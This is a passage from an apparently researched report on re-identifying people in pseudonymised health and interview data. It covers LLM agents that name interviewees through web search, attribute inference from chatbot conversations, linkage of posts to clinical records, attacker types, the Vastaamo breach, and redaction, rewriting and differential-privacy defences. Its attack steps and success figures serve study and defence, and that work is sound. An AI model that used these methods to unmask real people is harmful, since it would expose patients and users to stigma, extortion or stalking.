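Li told Anthropic about the attack the day after the release, and suggested taking the data down and asking the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published and that it had advised anyone who wanted anonymity not to share identifying details. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Yet the interviewer had told participants in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed"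 to them. By 8 January 2026 Anthropic had clarified the dataset's description but had not withdrawn the data. Some of the scientists had criticised colleagues or admitted doubts about their own technical skills, but a patient who trusted a similar assurance could be harmed much more by being identified.

### A test with known answers

Wen and Li created synthetic interviews about real people so that they could check matches. They started with 822 people who had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit community where people take questions about their lives and work, and had linked to web pages about themselves. An LLM collected personal details from those pages, then wrote an interview for each person in the style of Anthropic's, hinting at identifying facts instead of stating them. Reviewers redacted any remaining direct identifiers. About half of the collected details made it into the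 interviews. When 30 people tried to tell real interviews from synthetic ones, they were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing.

Wen and Li then asked LLMs in 15 configurations to name each interviewee, and blocked search results from r/IAmA. The best five configurations included the right name among their suggestions for 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. Most of the suggestions were wrong, but the models also gave confidence ratings. For the six strongest configurations with search, keeping only the confident suggestions raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%, so an attacker could discard most of the wrong names without knowing the right ones.

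Three models that anyone can download named between 15% and 28% of the interviewees without searching, using only what they had learned in training. Two of these, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, were also tested with search. In about half of their successful identifications, the model searched for the name before it had appeared in any result. Wen and Li reran those cases with search turned off, and the models still got about 80% of them right, so search had mostly confirmed a guess. In the other three of the five best configurations, search usually supplied the name.

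The hardest step was getting the right name to appear in the search results. Even the most successful configuration did this for only 53.3% of the interviews. Once the name had appeared, the models identified the interviewee 91.2% of the time.

Direct identifiers had already been removed from all the interviews, and further masking did little to prevent identification. Wen and Li took 143 interviews in which at least one model had identified the person and ran a standard program that masks named entities, such as people, places and organisations. At least one of 12 configurations still identified the person in 85.3% of these interviews, though the average success rate fell from 75.1% to 62.0%. The program changed only 0.42% of the characters, because a role, a project and a span of years described in ordinary words contain few names to mask. The 85.3% applies only to interviews in which a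 model could identify the person before the masking.

### How far patients resemble scientists

All 822 people had presented themselves to the public, and Wen and Li warn that their figures do not estimate the risk to the population as a whole. Their results by occupation suggest how much a public record matters. When only confident suggestions are counted, the models named professors 51% of the time on average and actors 6%. Wen and Li's explanation is that a professor's university, field and publications together point to one person, while an actor shares each credit with a large cast. The actors' interviews also contained only a quarter of the details collected about them, which may account for part of the gap. That may be because film roles rarely come up in a conversation about using AI at work.

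Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in anonymised descriptions of people, which an attacker had to match against about 400 candidates. When a small LLM extracted clues from the descriptions of famous people, the typical number of remaining candidates fell from 120 to 90. For people who were only slightly famous, the clues made almost no difference.

Most patients have even less of a public record. A web search for a woman who went into hospital in March after a break-up would probably not find her, because no public page mentions these events. Identification would therefore probably succeed much less often for patients in general than for scientists or people who introduce themselves on Reddit.

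But many patients also have jobs that leave traces online. When Ko and colleagues gave an agent the AOL search histories and access to sources such as professional directories, it used one person's professional role, region and public affiliations to narrow the search to a single individual. Nora's practice may well have a web page that introduces its nurses and their pets. Patients with rare diseases sometimes have fundraising pages or have told their stories to a newspaper.

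Someone who knows the patient, such as Nora's colleague or her former partner, may not need the web. These readers start with a candidate pool limited to a workplace or a family. Huang and colleagues warn that the number of plausible candidates can fall sharply when an attacker can restrict the search to one organisation or area. None of the attacks on interviews tested this kind of reader, so their results provide little evidence about the people who may be most likely to recognise a patient.

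If an LLM writes a record from a person's social media posts and keeps their real job, relatives and life events, a friend could recognise them as easily as in a clinician's note. A hospital database would be little help in identifying them, because the record's diagnosis and dates may not match those held by any hospital.

### Learning about someone without naming them

People can reveal a great deal about themselves in a conversation even if they stay anonymous. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 240 synthetic conversations. Each started from a profile taken from a US national health survey, with 21 attributes such as age, occupation, level of depression and history of counselling. One LLM played the person in the profile, with instructions to treat personal information as private,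 and talked to a chatbot that could not see the profile. Another LLM then read the conversation and ranked up to three guesses for each attribute for which it found evidence.

On average, it found evidence for nine of the 21 attributes per conversation. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. It therefore recovered about seven attributes per conversation with its first guesses, or between eight and nine with all three. The first-guess figures are more informative because three guesses can cover every possible value of some attributes, such as distress, which had only three levels.

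Simulated users in serious distress exposed no more personal information than those in mild distress, and long conversations exposed only slightly more than short ones. In the most extreme case, the LLM recovered 15 of the 21 attributes within three guesses, including 11 on the first guess. The recovered profile describes a married 43-year-old woman with a master's degree and a child at home. She treats patients in a hospital, has anxiety and depression, and received counselling in the past year but is no longer in therapy.

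This infers details about a person without identifying them. Many American women probably fit the description, and Wang and colleagues did not try to put a name to any profile. The NYU results also show that accurate inference does not always lead to identification. Jiang and colleagues' model predicted patients' sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time but rarely led to the right patient.

Inferred attributes can still identify someone, because many of them are quasi-identifiers. A large city has many women like the one in the extreme case, but a small hospital may employ only one. If her employer obtained the conversation, it might need only a staff list to identify her.

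Real conversations may give such a reader more identifying information. Wang and colleagues compared their synthetic conversations with transcripts of real counselling sessions and found evidence for almost the same number of attributes, about nine in each. However, 86% of the real sessions contained evidence of the client's sex, compared with 25% of the synthetic conversations, and 88% contained evidence of age, compared with 47%. The synthetic users revealed more about their symptoms. The experiment therefore probably overstates how much people reveal about their mental health and understates how much they reveal about who they are. The comparison is imperfect because the real clients were talking to counsellors, and people may tell a chatbot different things.

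The difference between inferring a diagnosis and identifying a person hardly matters when whoever reads the conversations already knows who the user is. A company whose chatbot requires an account may already have the user's name or email address. If it runs a model over the conversations, it can attach a probable diagnosis to a customer who never mentioned one.

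## Why joining the two sources raises the risk

Someone who reads a research dataset usually starts without a name, so the risk of re-identification depends on how many people match the details in a record. Posts and clinical records contain different details, so joining them can leave very few people who match.

In an invented city of 1,000,000 people, half are women, 1.5% are exactly Nora's age and 1% do her kind of work. In a given month, 0.2% enter a psychiatric ward.

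| What the attacker knows about Nora | Calculation | Expected number of matches |
|---|---|---|
| From the posts: sex, age and occupation | 1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.015 × 0.01 | 75 |
| From the record: sex, age and month of admission | 1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.015 × 0.002 | 15 |
| From both | 1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.015 × 0.01 × 0.002 | 0.15 |

With 0.15 expected matches, most combinations like Nora's fit nobody in the city. Nora does fit hers, and the other 74 people in her group each have a 0.2% chance of an admission that month, so the chance that she is the only match is 0.998 to the power of 74, or about 86%. The admission rate is probably too high, since it means 2,000 admissions a month, and a lower rate would make Nora even more likely to be the only match.

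Multiplying the shares assumes that the facts are independent, which they rarely are. If women hold nine in ten of the jobs in Nora's field, 135 women of her age work in it rather than 75, and the final figure rises to 0.27. For a man of the same age in the same job, it falls to 0.03. If instead people in Nora's group enter hospital three times as often as everyone else, the figure is 0.45, and the chance that she is the only match drops to 64%.

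A fact adds no identifying information if another known fact already implies it. If Nora's posts describe her admission in March, a record that repeats it does not narrow down who she could be. A record derived from her posts never does, because every true detail in it came from them.

The month of admission also helps only those who can find out who was in hospital. A stranger might narrow the search to the 75 people and get no further, while Nora's colleague remembers who was away in March. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (Ford, Pillinger and colleagues, 2025) explains that the risk grows with each characteristic that appears in both the protected data and the intruder's own information.

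### A measurement from emergency visits

*PrivMeSA* provides the best measurement of how identifying details accumulate. In it, an LLM inside a hospital queries outside models for advice about emergency patients. For 100 patients with three to ten visits each, the researchers counted how many of the registry's 205,504 patients matched the details in the messages about one visit, and how many matched the details from all of that patient's visits.

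| Protection | Cases narrowed to ten or fewer people, one visit | Patients narrowed to ten or fewer people, all visits | Median number of matches, one visit and all visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to protect privacy | 48% | 92% | 12 and 1 |
| Rewriting each message before sending it | 1% | 8% | 7,265 and 1,183 |

Rewriting made nearly every visit look safe by itself, but one patient in twelve was still at risk of re-identification once the visits were linked. When a smaller LLM did the rewriting, the shares at risk were 42% for single visits and 91% for linked visits.

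These were not psychiatric patients, and the test linked hospital visits to each other, not to social media posts. It also assumed a strong attacker who could search the whole registry and knew which visits belonged to the same person. In a linked profile, the research team has already grouped each person's records. Ford and colleagues describe a Scottish study of a year's discharge summaries from three Edinburgh hospitals. That study also found that linked or multiple records made a patient easier to identify.

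### How posts and records expose each other

If a linked profile contains one of Nora's posts word for word, an attacker who searches for a sentence from it may find her Reddit account and then identify her, even if the clinic redacted its notes carefully. Software that matches accounts by their content may find her even if the research team reworded the post.

Dates can connect a clinical record to a social media account even without a quotation. *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data* (Behre, Kesztyüs and colleagues, 2026) lists the date of admission and the length of stay among the particularly risky quasi-identifiers. An outsider may be able to infer both if a frequent poster stops posting in hospital. Suppose an attacker has the histories of 10,000 accounts, and 3% of them, or 300, were silent during Nora's eleven days in March. If she had a second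 admission and the same share were silent then, 9 would remain, and a third admission would leave fewer than one. In practice the gaps are not independent, because people who seldom post are silent most of the time. Some patients also post from the ward. The method would work best on people who post every day, who were more common among the Penn volunteers who shared their data than among those who did not.

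An attacker can also match a record to a public report of the same event. *Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports* describes how a Canadian broadcaster obtained a government database of suspected drug reactions. The broadcaster compared it with obituaries, identified a 26-year-old woman who had died while taking a certain medication, and contacted her family. Patients may write online about their psychiatric admissions, which newspapers rarely report.

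Published papers often make re-identification easier by naming the hospital and giving the cohort's recruitment dates, age range and diagnoses. If Nora's colleague knows that she is one of 400 participants, the calculation starts from 400 people instead of a million. Using the same shares as before, the expected number of other participants who match her sex, age and occupation is 0.03, so the colleague does not need the month of admission. Participants may reveal that they are in the cohort by posting that they have joined a study.

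Once someone has found the right entry, they can read all of it. *Participation in patient support forums* concluded that people with rare diseases often reveal enough in such forums for a motivated attacker to find them in healthcare datasets. The attacker would already know about the rare disease, but would also learn about the person's other illnesses, disabilities and procedures. A linked profile also exposes the posts, because a hospital employee who recognises Nora's admission can go on to read six years of posts she wrote under a pseudonym.

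### Who might try

Attackers differ in what they already have and what they want.

| Attacker | Already has | Might want | Still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquaintance | Knowledge of the patient's job, family and absences | To satisfy curiosity or gain an advantage in a dispute | A copy of the data |
| Approved data recipient | The dataset | In most cases, only to do research | A second source that contains names |
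| Insider with the linkage key | The dataset and the means to reverse its codes | To look up someone they know, or to sell the data | Nothing |
| Social media platform | Account details and every post | To learn about its users' health | The clinical data |
| Insurer or employer | Names, ages and perhaps records of claims or absences | To avoid a costly customer or employee | A copy of the data |
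| Extortionist | Whatever they can steal | Money | Names and contact details, if the data lack them |

Behre and colleagues rate attackers by motivation, skills and resources. An attacker may have one without the others, such as an acquaintance who has a strong interest in one patient but no technical skill. Lermen and colleagues' four-stage software would be useful both to a stalker looking for one victim's account and to a company combining thousands of people's accounts.

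Insiders may not need a re-identification technique. In September 2026 a court in Oulu, Finland, was hearing a case against 52 people charged over access to an injured doctor's patient records in 2023. Nearly all of them deny the charges (Pohjola, 2026, *Urkittiinko OYSissa vammautuneen lääkärin tietoja uteliaisuudesta vai osana normaalia työskentelyä?*). The dispute is over whether the access was out of curiosity or part of normal work, which is hard to settle because the same access serves both purposes. An insider who has the hospital's patient table but not the key could try to match redacted notes to the table, as the *DIRI* software did.

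A platform could learn which of its users are in a hospital study without seeing any clinical data. When Penn's participants added the research app to their Facebook accounts, Facebook could presumably see which accounts had done so.

*Guidelines for sharing individual level patient data* (2026) sets out four steps an insurer or employer would have to complete to harm a participant using published data. They must know that the person took part, find the person's row, learn something new from it and have a realistic way to use it against them. The paper is about laboratory results, for which each step is a real obstacle. Linking social media posts to clinical records makes two of these steps easier, because posts help to identify the row and psychiatric notes are likely to contain something the insurer or employer did not know.

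There is little direct evidence of insurers or employers re-identifying people in health data. In *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011) repeat an anecdote about a banker who used loan applications to find borrowers in a cancer registry. They note that people are unlikely to publish the details of such an attack.

### Vastaamo

In Finland, an extortionist obtained therapy records that already had patients' names attached. Kaleva's *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (2026) reports that courts found Aleksanteri Kivimäki broke into the systems of the psychotherapy provider Vastaamo in November 2018 and downloaded its patient database. In October 2020, a blackmailer demanded 40 bitcoin (about 450,000 euros) from the company and threatened to publish 100 patient profiles a day. According to Krebs on Security (2024), the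 company did not pay, and the blackmailer began emailing patients to demand 500 euros each.

The database covered about 33,000 patients, many of them children or people in treatment for severe trauma. More than 24,000 people reported receiving demands, according to The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach*. Many refused to pay, and their therapy notes appeared online. In February 2026 an appeal court sentenced Kivimäki to six years and eleven months in prison, finding that the crimes had caused exceptional harm to many especially vulnerable victims. The conviction became final in July, when the Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal. Kivimäki has denied carrying out the attack.

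Bitdefender's *Some Vastaamo patients took their own lives after therapy session leak* reports that Jenni Raiskio, a lawyer whose firm represents about 1,500 victims of the Vastaamo breach, told the court that relatives had contacted the firm about patients who had taken their own lives after the records were published. Her account does not establish what caused any of the deaths. Piiroinen (2026) explains in *Vastaamo-uhrien korvausten maksimi 2 000 euroon* that victims can receive 1,000 to 2,000 euros for their suffering, depending on how sensitive their notes were. A breach like this can also harm people who were never patients. *Cybersecurity* (2023), a paper on digital mental health, gives the example of a patient who names an abuser in therapy.

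In the Vastaamo breach, the attacker stole therapy notes that already had names attached. The case is therefore evidence of the harm that named notes can cause, but not of how often someone could re-identify people in a pseudonymised dataset. A thief who stole linked profiles without names would first have to identify the people in them. But Lermen and colleagues' web searches were so cheap that one payment of 500 euros would cover more than a hundred attempts.

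### Few known attacks on health data

Sceptics argue that such attacks are much more common in theory than in practice. El Emam and colleagues searched the literature up to October 2010 and found 14 successful attacks, six of them on health data. On average, the attackers identified 26% of the records overall and 34% in health datasets. These averages are unreliable because many of the studies were small, and the confidence interval for health data runs from 0 to 74%. Researchers carried out 11 of the 14 attacks to test or demonstrate the risk.

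The data holder had followed a recognised de-identification standard in only two cases, and only one of those involved health data. The US health department commissioned that test, in which researchers correctly identified 2 of 15,000 patients, or 0.013%. El Emam and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to judge de-identification methods, but that data holders should keep using the best ones available. They had a professional interest in the question, which they disclosed in a 2015 correction. El Emam had founded the company Privacy Analytics, and all four of them did consulting work on de-identification.

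Later searches have still found few attacks on health data. Henriksen-Bulmer and Jeary, in *Re-Identification Attacks*, found a "worryingly rising number" of successful attacks on open data of all kinds, and Behre and colleagues put the total for 2011 to 2016 at 30. But when Behre and colleagues searched for attacks on patient data up to November 2024, they found so few that they had to include other kinds of data.

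In *Global healthcare fairness*, Seastedt, Schwab and colleagues (2022) also searched five years of coverage in more than 10,000 US news publications. Of 186 relevant stories, 23 discussed an actual re-identification, and none of these involved health data. Seastedt and colleagues argue that hackers who break into hospital servers are a far bigger problem, and that restricting open data would slow medical research and leave poorer countries further behind. Ford and colleagues know of no case in which a patient has been re-identified because health data was shared in the UK.

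This evidence carries some weight, since journalists would probably have reported a well-documented case. But a jealous former partner who recognises someone in a dataset has no reason to announce it, and the patient may never find out. El Emam and colleagues acknowledge that unpublished attacks could move their averages in either direction, because both successful and failed attacks may go unpublished.

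The figure of 2 in 15,000 is also weak evidence of the risk for linked profiles. The data in that test met HIPAA's Safe Harbor standard, which requires the removal of every date more specific than a year. Studies of what people post before a diagnosis or an admission need exact dates, so their linked profiles would not meet the standard. Even data that meet it may be vulnerable when an outside account of the same event exists. *Re-identification potential of structured health data* (Drechsler and Pauly, 2024) cites an attack that used newspaper reports to identify almost half of the patients who had been in accidents in a public dataset anonymised under HIPAA's rules. Psychiatric patients' own posts could be used to identify them in the same way.

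### The missing test

No published study appears to have attacked a real dataset that joins people's social media posts to their clinical records. In *New threats to health data privacy* (2011), researchers simulated part of such an attack on a woman they call Jean. They found five online profiles that were very probably hers, and combined them to recover her full name, date of birth, home address, occupation and some laboratory results. They argued, but did not test, that an attacker with these details would be highly likely to recognise her record if her hospital published de-identified data.

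Other researchers think such arguments exaggerate the danger. Behre and colleagues describe a model by Xia and others that accounts for an attacker's limited abilities and for whether people reveal that they are in a dataset. The model produced much lower estimates of the risk from voter lists and social media posts.

The size of the risk for linked profiles is therefore inferred from separate tests of posts, clinical notes and repeated hospital visits, rather than measured directly. A team that holds a linkage key could measure it, because the key would let the team check which matches were correct. With its participants' consent, the team could try to re-identify the people in its own profiles on its own servers and publish only the precision and recall.

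## Redacting and rewriting the text

Teams usually change clinical text before releasing it, to make the patients harder to recognise. They can delete identifying details, replace them with false ones, make them vaguer, or write a different story about someone with the same illness. The table applies each method to an invented passage from Nora's admission note.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Nora Pike, 34, a veterinary nurse in Leeds, came into hospital on 9 March 2026. Her partner had left on 16 February and taken one of their two greyhounds. She stopped sleeping, and on 5 March she walked out of a night shift during an operation on a dog. Dr Amin replaced sertraline with mirtazapine. |
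| Identifiers deleted | [NAME], 34, a veterinary nurse in [PLACE], came into hospital on [DATE]. Her partner had left on [DATE] and taken one of their two greyhounds. She stopped sleeping, and on [DATE] she walked out of a night shift during an operation on a dog. [NAME] replaced sertraline with mirtazapine. |
| Identifiers replaced | Clare Dunn, 34, a veterinary nurse in Derby, came into hospital on 2 May 2026. Her partner had left on 11 April and taken one of their two greyhounds. She stopped sleeping, and on 28 April she walked out of a night shift during an operation on a dog. Dr Lowe replaced sertraline with mirtazapine. |
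| Details generalised | A woman in her thirties who works with animals came into hospital in the first half of 2026. A relationship had ended a few weeks earlier. She stopped sleeping and walked out of work. Her doctor changed her antidepressant. |
| Story rewritten | A pastry chef of 38 came into hospital three weeks after his brother, who shared his flat, moved abroad. He stopped sleeping, and four days before he came in he left the kitchen in the middle of dinner service. His doctor replaced sertraline with mirtazapine. |

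Nora's colleague could still recognise her by the job, the greyhounds and the abandoned operation if the identifiers were deleted or replaced. False identifiers would at least mislead a stranger into looking for her in Derby. The generalised version could describe many people, but it leaves out the drug names and the night work, which might help explain the insomnia. The rewritten version changes everything except Nora's treatment and the course of her illness.

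A linked profile contains both clinical notes and social media posts, so changing the notes alone does little to protect a patient who has posted about greyhounds for six years. The team also has to redact or rewrite the posts and make the changes consistent across both.

### What redaction software misses

Researchers score redaction software against notes in which people have marked the identifiers by hand. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) found in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* that both the software and the people marking the notes can miss identifiers.

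The test used 100 notes from the cancer service of Texas Children's Hospital in Houston, in which three trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. Two purpose-built programs found 76% and 80% of them, though the first normally works with a list of each patient's known details, which it did not have here. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the best balance of precision and recall among eight LLMs, found 96%.

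Of the 211 identifiers that Claude missed, 61 were local, such as the abbreviation "TCH" or the name of a hospital building. A building name that seems harmless can point to one child when combined with a rare diagnosis and a date. When the researchers described these local identifiers in their instructions, Claude missed only 13 of the 61.

The LLMs also masked 414 items that were not in the answer key, and these were scored as mistakes. An expert reviewed 49 examples and confirmed that all were real identifiers. The team then corrected the key for the ten notes where it differed most from the LLMs' output, which added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. With standard instructions, Claude had caught 97% of the identifiers in those ten notes under the old key, but it caught 85% under the corrected one. With more specific instructions, it caught 98% under the corrected key. Because the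 team chose the notes with the most disagreement, the key probably has fewer gaps in the average note. But a hospital that buys software because it scored 97% may be relying on an answer key that missed the same kinds of identifiers as the software.

*Morpheus* (2026) tested redaction software for Greek clinical text. The software removed 7,666 of 7,937 identifiers (96.6%). Here too, most of the identifiers it missed were those of institutions (199 of 271). None of the 271 was a patient's own complete identifier.

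Software can also do worse on notes from a hospital it wasn't trained on. Posada, Datta and Desai (2026), in *TIDE 2.0*, tested a program trained on notes from Stanford Medicine. It found 88% of the identifiers in other Stanford notes and 77% in notes from a second institution. For hospital names, the rate fell from 79% to 39%. These figures count an identifier as found only if the program marked most of it and labeled it correctly. Regardless of label, the program marked 99% of the characters in identifiers at Stanford and 95% at the second institution.

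A system could score perfectly and still leave Nora's job in her note. The annotators at the second institution had marked occupations, but Posada and colleagues left these out of the scoring because HIPAA's Safe Harbor rule does not list them. Details like occupation help explain why masking fully protected so few of the interviewees in Wen and Li's test.

### False identifiers and shifted dates

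TIDE 2.0 replaces the identifiers it finds with realistic false ones. It calculates each false value from the true value and a secret key, so each name always gets the same false name and researchers can follow a patient from note to note. It shifts all of a patient's dates earlier or later by the same number of days, between 3 and 180. In the example above, every date in Nora's passage shifted by 54 days, so her partner still left 21 days before the admission.

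The software uses a secret key to calculate each false name from the true one, so there is no list matching true names to false ones for anyone to steal. But someone who obtains the key can run likely names through the software and see which false name each one produces. Using a new key for each release prevents readers from connecting two releases by their false names, although the stories in them would still match.

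False names may also make it harder to spot real names that the software missed. A real name stands out among bracketed gaps, but a reader cannot tell it apart from false names. Posada and colleagues did not test whether false names hide real ones, nor did they try to re-identify anyone in the output.

Shifting dates is less effective in a linked profile. Suppose the team shifts the dates of Nora's posts along with those in her note. A reader who finds one of the original posts on Reddit can compare its real date with the date in the profile and work out the shift for everything else. Even without finding a post that way, a reader could match two admissions 143 days apart to two gaps in her posting 143 days apart.

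Replacing the identifiers in a clinical note leaves the patient's real history in the text. *SHIELD* (2026) describes a collection of Stanford notes with replaced names and shifted dates. The S in its name stands for "synthetic", but only the identifiers are synthetic, and the clinical narratives are real.

Wen and Li also tried replacing the identifying facts in their interviews with plausible false ones. This cut the LLMs' average success at identifying the speaker from 75.1% to 34.2%, and in 44 of the 143 interviews no LLM could do so. In other interviews, some LLMs detected that the false facts did not fit but disregarded them as transcription errors. False facts may also lead an attacker to an innocent person whom they happen to describe.

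### Rewriting a psychiatric history

Lim and Kim (2026), in *Anonpsy*, disguise a psychiatric history by changing its life events while trying to preserve the illness.

An LLM first turns the history into a graph, a network of points joined by labelled lines. The points represent symptoms, diagnoses, treatments, past history and the latest visit to a clinician. A line might show that a drug treats a symptom. The graph records times as days before or after the visit, so Nora's insomnia would start on day −21 instead of a calendar date. It also divides each episode of a symptom into a situation, a thought, an emotion and a behaviour, so the software can change the situation on its own.

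The software then alters the graph. Fixed rules change details such as age and test results within clinical limits so that, for example, a patient does not become too young for the diagnosis. The LLM rewrites the situations and other personal context. The order and length of events stay the same, as do the lines between the points. Finally, the LLM writes a new history from the altered graph.

Lim and Kim tested this on 90 teaching cases written by clinicians. For ten of them, five psychiatrists read the original and then two disguised versions, one from Anonpsy and one rewritten directly by the same LLM. The detailed prompt for direct rewriting included instructions to change distinctive life events and check the result. The psychiatrists rated the risk of re-identification from 1 to 5, where 3 meant that a knowledgeable insider could plausibly recognise the patient. Anonpsy averaged 1.54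 and direct rewriting 2.80. No Anonpsy version scored above 3, and in 41 of 50 comparisons the psychiatrists judged the direct rewrite closer to the original.

The psychiatrists also diagnosed patients from another ten cases, and did about equally well with the original, directly rewritten and Anonpsy versions. They agreed that the official diagnosis fitted 90% of the time for the Anonpsy versions and 96% for each of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but a test with ten cases could easily have missed a moderate drop.

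Rare diagnoses can still make a rewritten case recognisable. Two psychiatrists gave the same Anonpsy case a 3 because the patient had Lyme disease. They said clinicians often refer to such a case by its diagnosis, so it felt recognisable even though the story had changed. Anonpsy is designed to keep the diagnosis, and replacing it with a broader category would make the record useless to anyone studying that illness.

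These ratings are impressions of risk, since nobody tried to re-identify a patient. Teaching cases are also more orderly than real notes, which can be too short or fragmented to turn into a graph.

Anonpsy's approach probably suits post-derived records better than linked profiles. Wan and colleagues already invented past experiences for their simulated patients, so they would lose little by also inventing the jobs and family events. But the Penn models predicted diagnoses from patients' everyday language, which rewriting the posts would change.

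### Anonymised text against web search

Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification*, tested rewritten text against LLMs that could search the web. They first ran an existing attack on all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviews and kept the 53 transcripts for which it found verifiable evidence pointing to one person or a small group, such as a paper's coauthors. All 53 were therefore identifiable before any anonymization.

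The AURA method starts with an LLM that searches the web to find which details in a transcript could identify the speaker. It adds these to a standard list of eight, including age, occupation and place of birth. An LLM then repeatedly guesses the listed details from the text and rewrites the text until it can no longer guess them or reaches a set number of rounds. The software compares the result with the original to find the risky passages, then masks them.

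The LLM then writes several sets of replacements for only the masked passages. The software scores each set on how much a reader could still infer and how much useful content is lost. It rejects sets that are too specific and picks the most private of the rest, using the loss of content only to break ties.

To measure usefulness, the researchers listed 340 facts about the speakers and 732 about what they said. They combined these into 4,758 pairs, because a researcher often wants to know what kind of person said something. Three LLMs then tried to identify the speakers from the treated transcripts.

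| Treatment | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Combinations of facts retained |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names and other listed identifiers | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One LLM rewrite with brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| One LLM rewrite with detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| An earlier LLM method that rewrites repeatedly | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA with the eight standard details and those found by search | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |

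The ranges for speakers identified run from the least to the most successful attacking LLM. The detailed instructions gave less protection than the brief ones, probably because they also specified what to preserve.

The facts AURA lost were mostly about the speakers; it kept between 96% and 98% of the facts about what they had said. This trade-off suits a study of how people use AI at work, but it suits psychiatry less well, because a patient's age, family and job can be relevant to their illness.

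The sample was small, and the attackers were searching for people with a public record. Li and colleagues do not claim that AURA would withstand future models, and today's best models are stronger than the three they used. Their test, like the earlier attacks on interviews, did not include readers who know the speaker.

### Style and content

AURA replaces only the risky passages, so the rest of the text keeps the person's own wording. That wording could help an attacker who has other writing by the same person to identify them. Chatbot companies often have such writing, so some users send their messages through a service that first removes their name and internet address.

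*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot company could recognise anonymous users. The software compared embeddings of their conversations with those of earlier conversations whose authors were known. It correctly matched at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of about 30 programmers, and for up to about 10% of users in a much larger general collection. At the setting used for these results, it also wrongly matched 10% of people who were not in its files. Random guessing correctly matched no more than 5% of the programmers and 1% of the general users.

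The researchers then applied several defences. One rewrote every message in a formal style. Another replaced names with placeholders and removed emoji, unusual capitalisation and catchphrases. A third, which they designed themselves, added text intended to mislead the embedding software. None substantially reduced the number of people recognised.

Part of the reason is that a single matched conversation was enough for a person to count as recognised, so a defence had to work on every conversation. The other part is that embeddings mainly capture what a text is about. If Nora writes "cant sleep AGAIN, dog's fine tho", a style defence might produce "I am once more unable to sleep, although the dog is well." The rewrite removes her spelling habits, but the software can still match the insomnia and the dog to her earlier conversations.

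Changing the content, by contrast, leaves the writing style intact. If the dog becomes a cat and the insomnia stays, "cant sleep AGAIN, cat's fine tho" still has Nora's missing apostrophe, her capitals and her "tho". Software that compares writing habits could use these even when two texts are about different things. In the general collection, counts of four-character sequences, which pick up spelling and punctuation as well as subject, worked about as well as embeddings. A dataset that includes a person's own posts or messages therefore needs changes to both content and style. A clinician's note has less of the patient's style to hide, apart from direct quotations.

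Rewording can still defeat a simple search for a quotation, as it often did in Reagle's test.

### Differential privacy

None of these methods comes with a mathematical limit on what a reader can learn. Differential privacy sets one by adding randomness. For text, the software may replace each word at random, under this rule:

Pr(output | word A) ≤ e^ε × Pr(output | word B)

For any two original words A and B, the rule requires that no output be much more likely under one than under the other. The number ε (epsilon) sets how much more likely an output can be, and a smaller ε gives more privacy.

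Suppose the software can choose from only three words, "greyhound", "cat" and "horse". It keeps the original word half the time and switches to each of the others a quarter of the time. The output "greyhound" has a probability of 1/2 if Nora wrote "greyhound" and 1/4 if she wrote "cat". The ratio is 2, so ε is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. A reader who had thought the three words equally likely would, after seeing "greyhound" in the output, be 50% sure that Nora wrote it, up from 33%. With ε = 10, the ratio could be as high as 22,000, and the software could keep the original word 99.99% of the time.

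The limits for the individual words add up. If Nora's passage has 100 words, each with ε = 0.69, the limit for the whole passage is ε = 69, which guarantees very little.

Miranda, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes*, tested this approach on 102 notes from intensive care patients. One of their two methods, metric differential privacy, adds random noise to a word's embedding and substitutes the word closest to the result. A little noise might turn "greyhound" into "whippet", and a lot might turn it into "invoice". This method makes the original word harder to distinguish from words with similar meanings than from unrelated words. The other method picks a substitute from a randomly sized list of similar words.

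Miranda and colleagues measured privacy by the share of identifying details left in the text. The second method left up to 76% of them when it added little noise. The share stayed below 10% only when an LLM redacted the notes before either method added noise, so the researchers recommend redacting first.

The noise badly damaged the notes. The researchers trained models on each treated version to recognise drugs and disorders and to judge whether a drug had caused a disorder.

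| Training notes | F1 score, recognising drugs and disorders | F1 score, judging whether a drug caused a disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Redacted by an LLM | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Best result with noise, with or without redaction | 0.51 | 0.33 |

Both of the best results with noise came at ε = 512, although Miranda and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical privacy guarantee weakens above about ε = 10. At ε = 8, they could not train a model for the harder task because too few usable examples remained.

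They also say that redacting first makes the noisy notes more useful, but their detailed results for recognising drugs and disorders are less consistent. At ε = 256, the first method scored 0.29 without redaction and 0.19 with it. Many of the other scores are exactly 0.1854, which suggests that those models learned nothing and gave the same answer every time. The evidence that redacting first improves privacy is much stronger.

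Li and colleagues found the same trade-off with another word-replacement method. At ε = 10 per word, none of the three LLMs identified anyone in the 53 interviews, but none of the combinations of facts remained. At ε = 140, 59.3% of the combinations remained, but the LLMs identified between 4 and 10 speakers. AURA was generally safer and more useful than this method.

### Damage to clinical meaning

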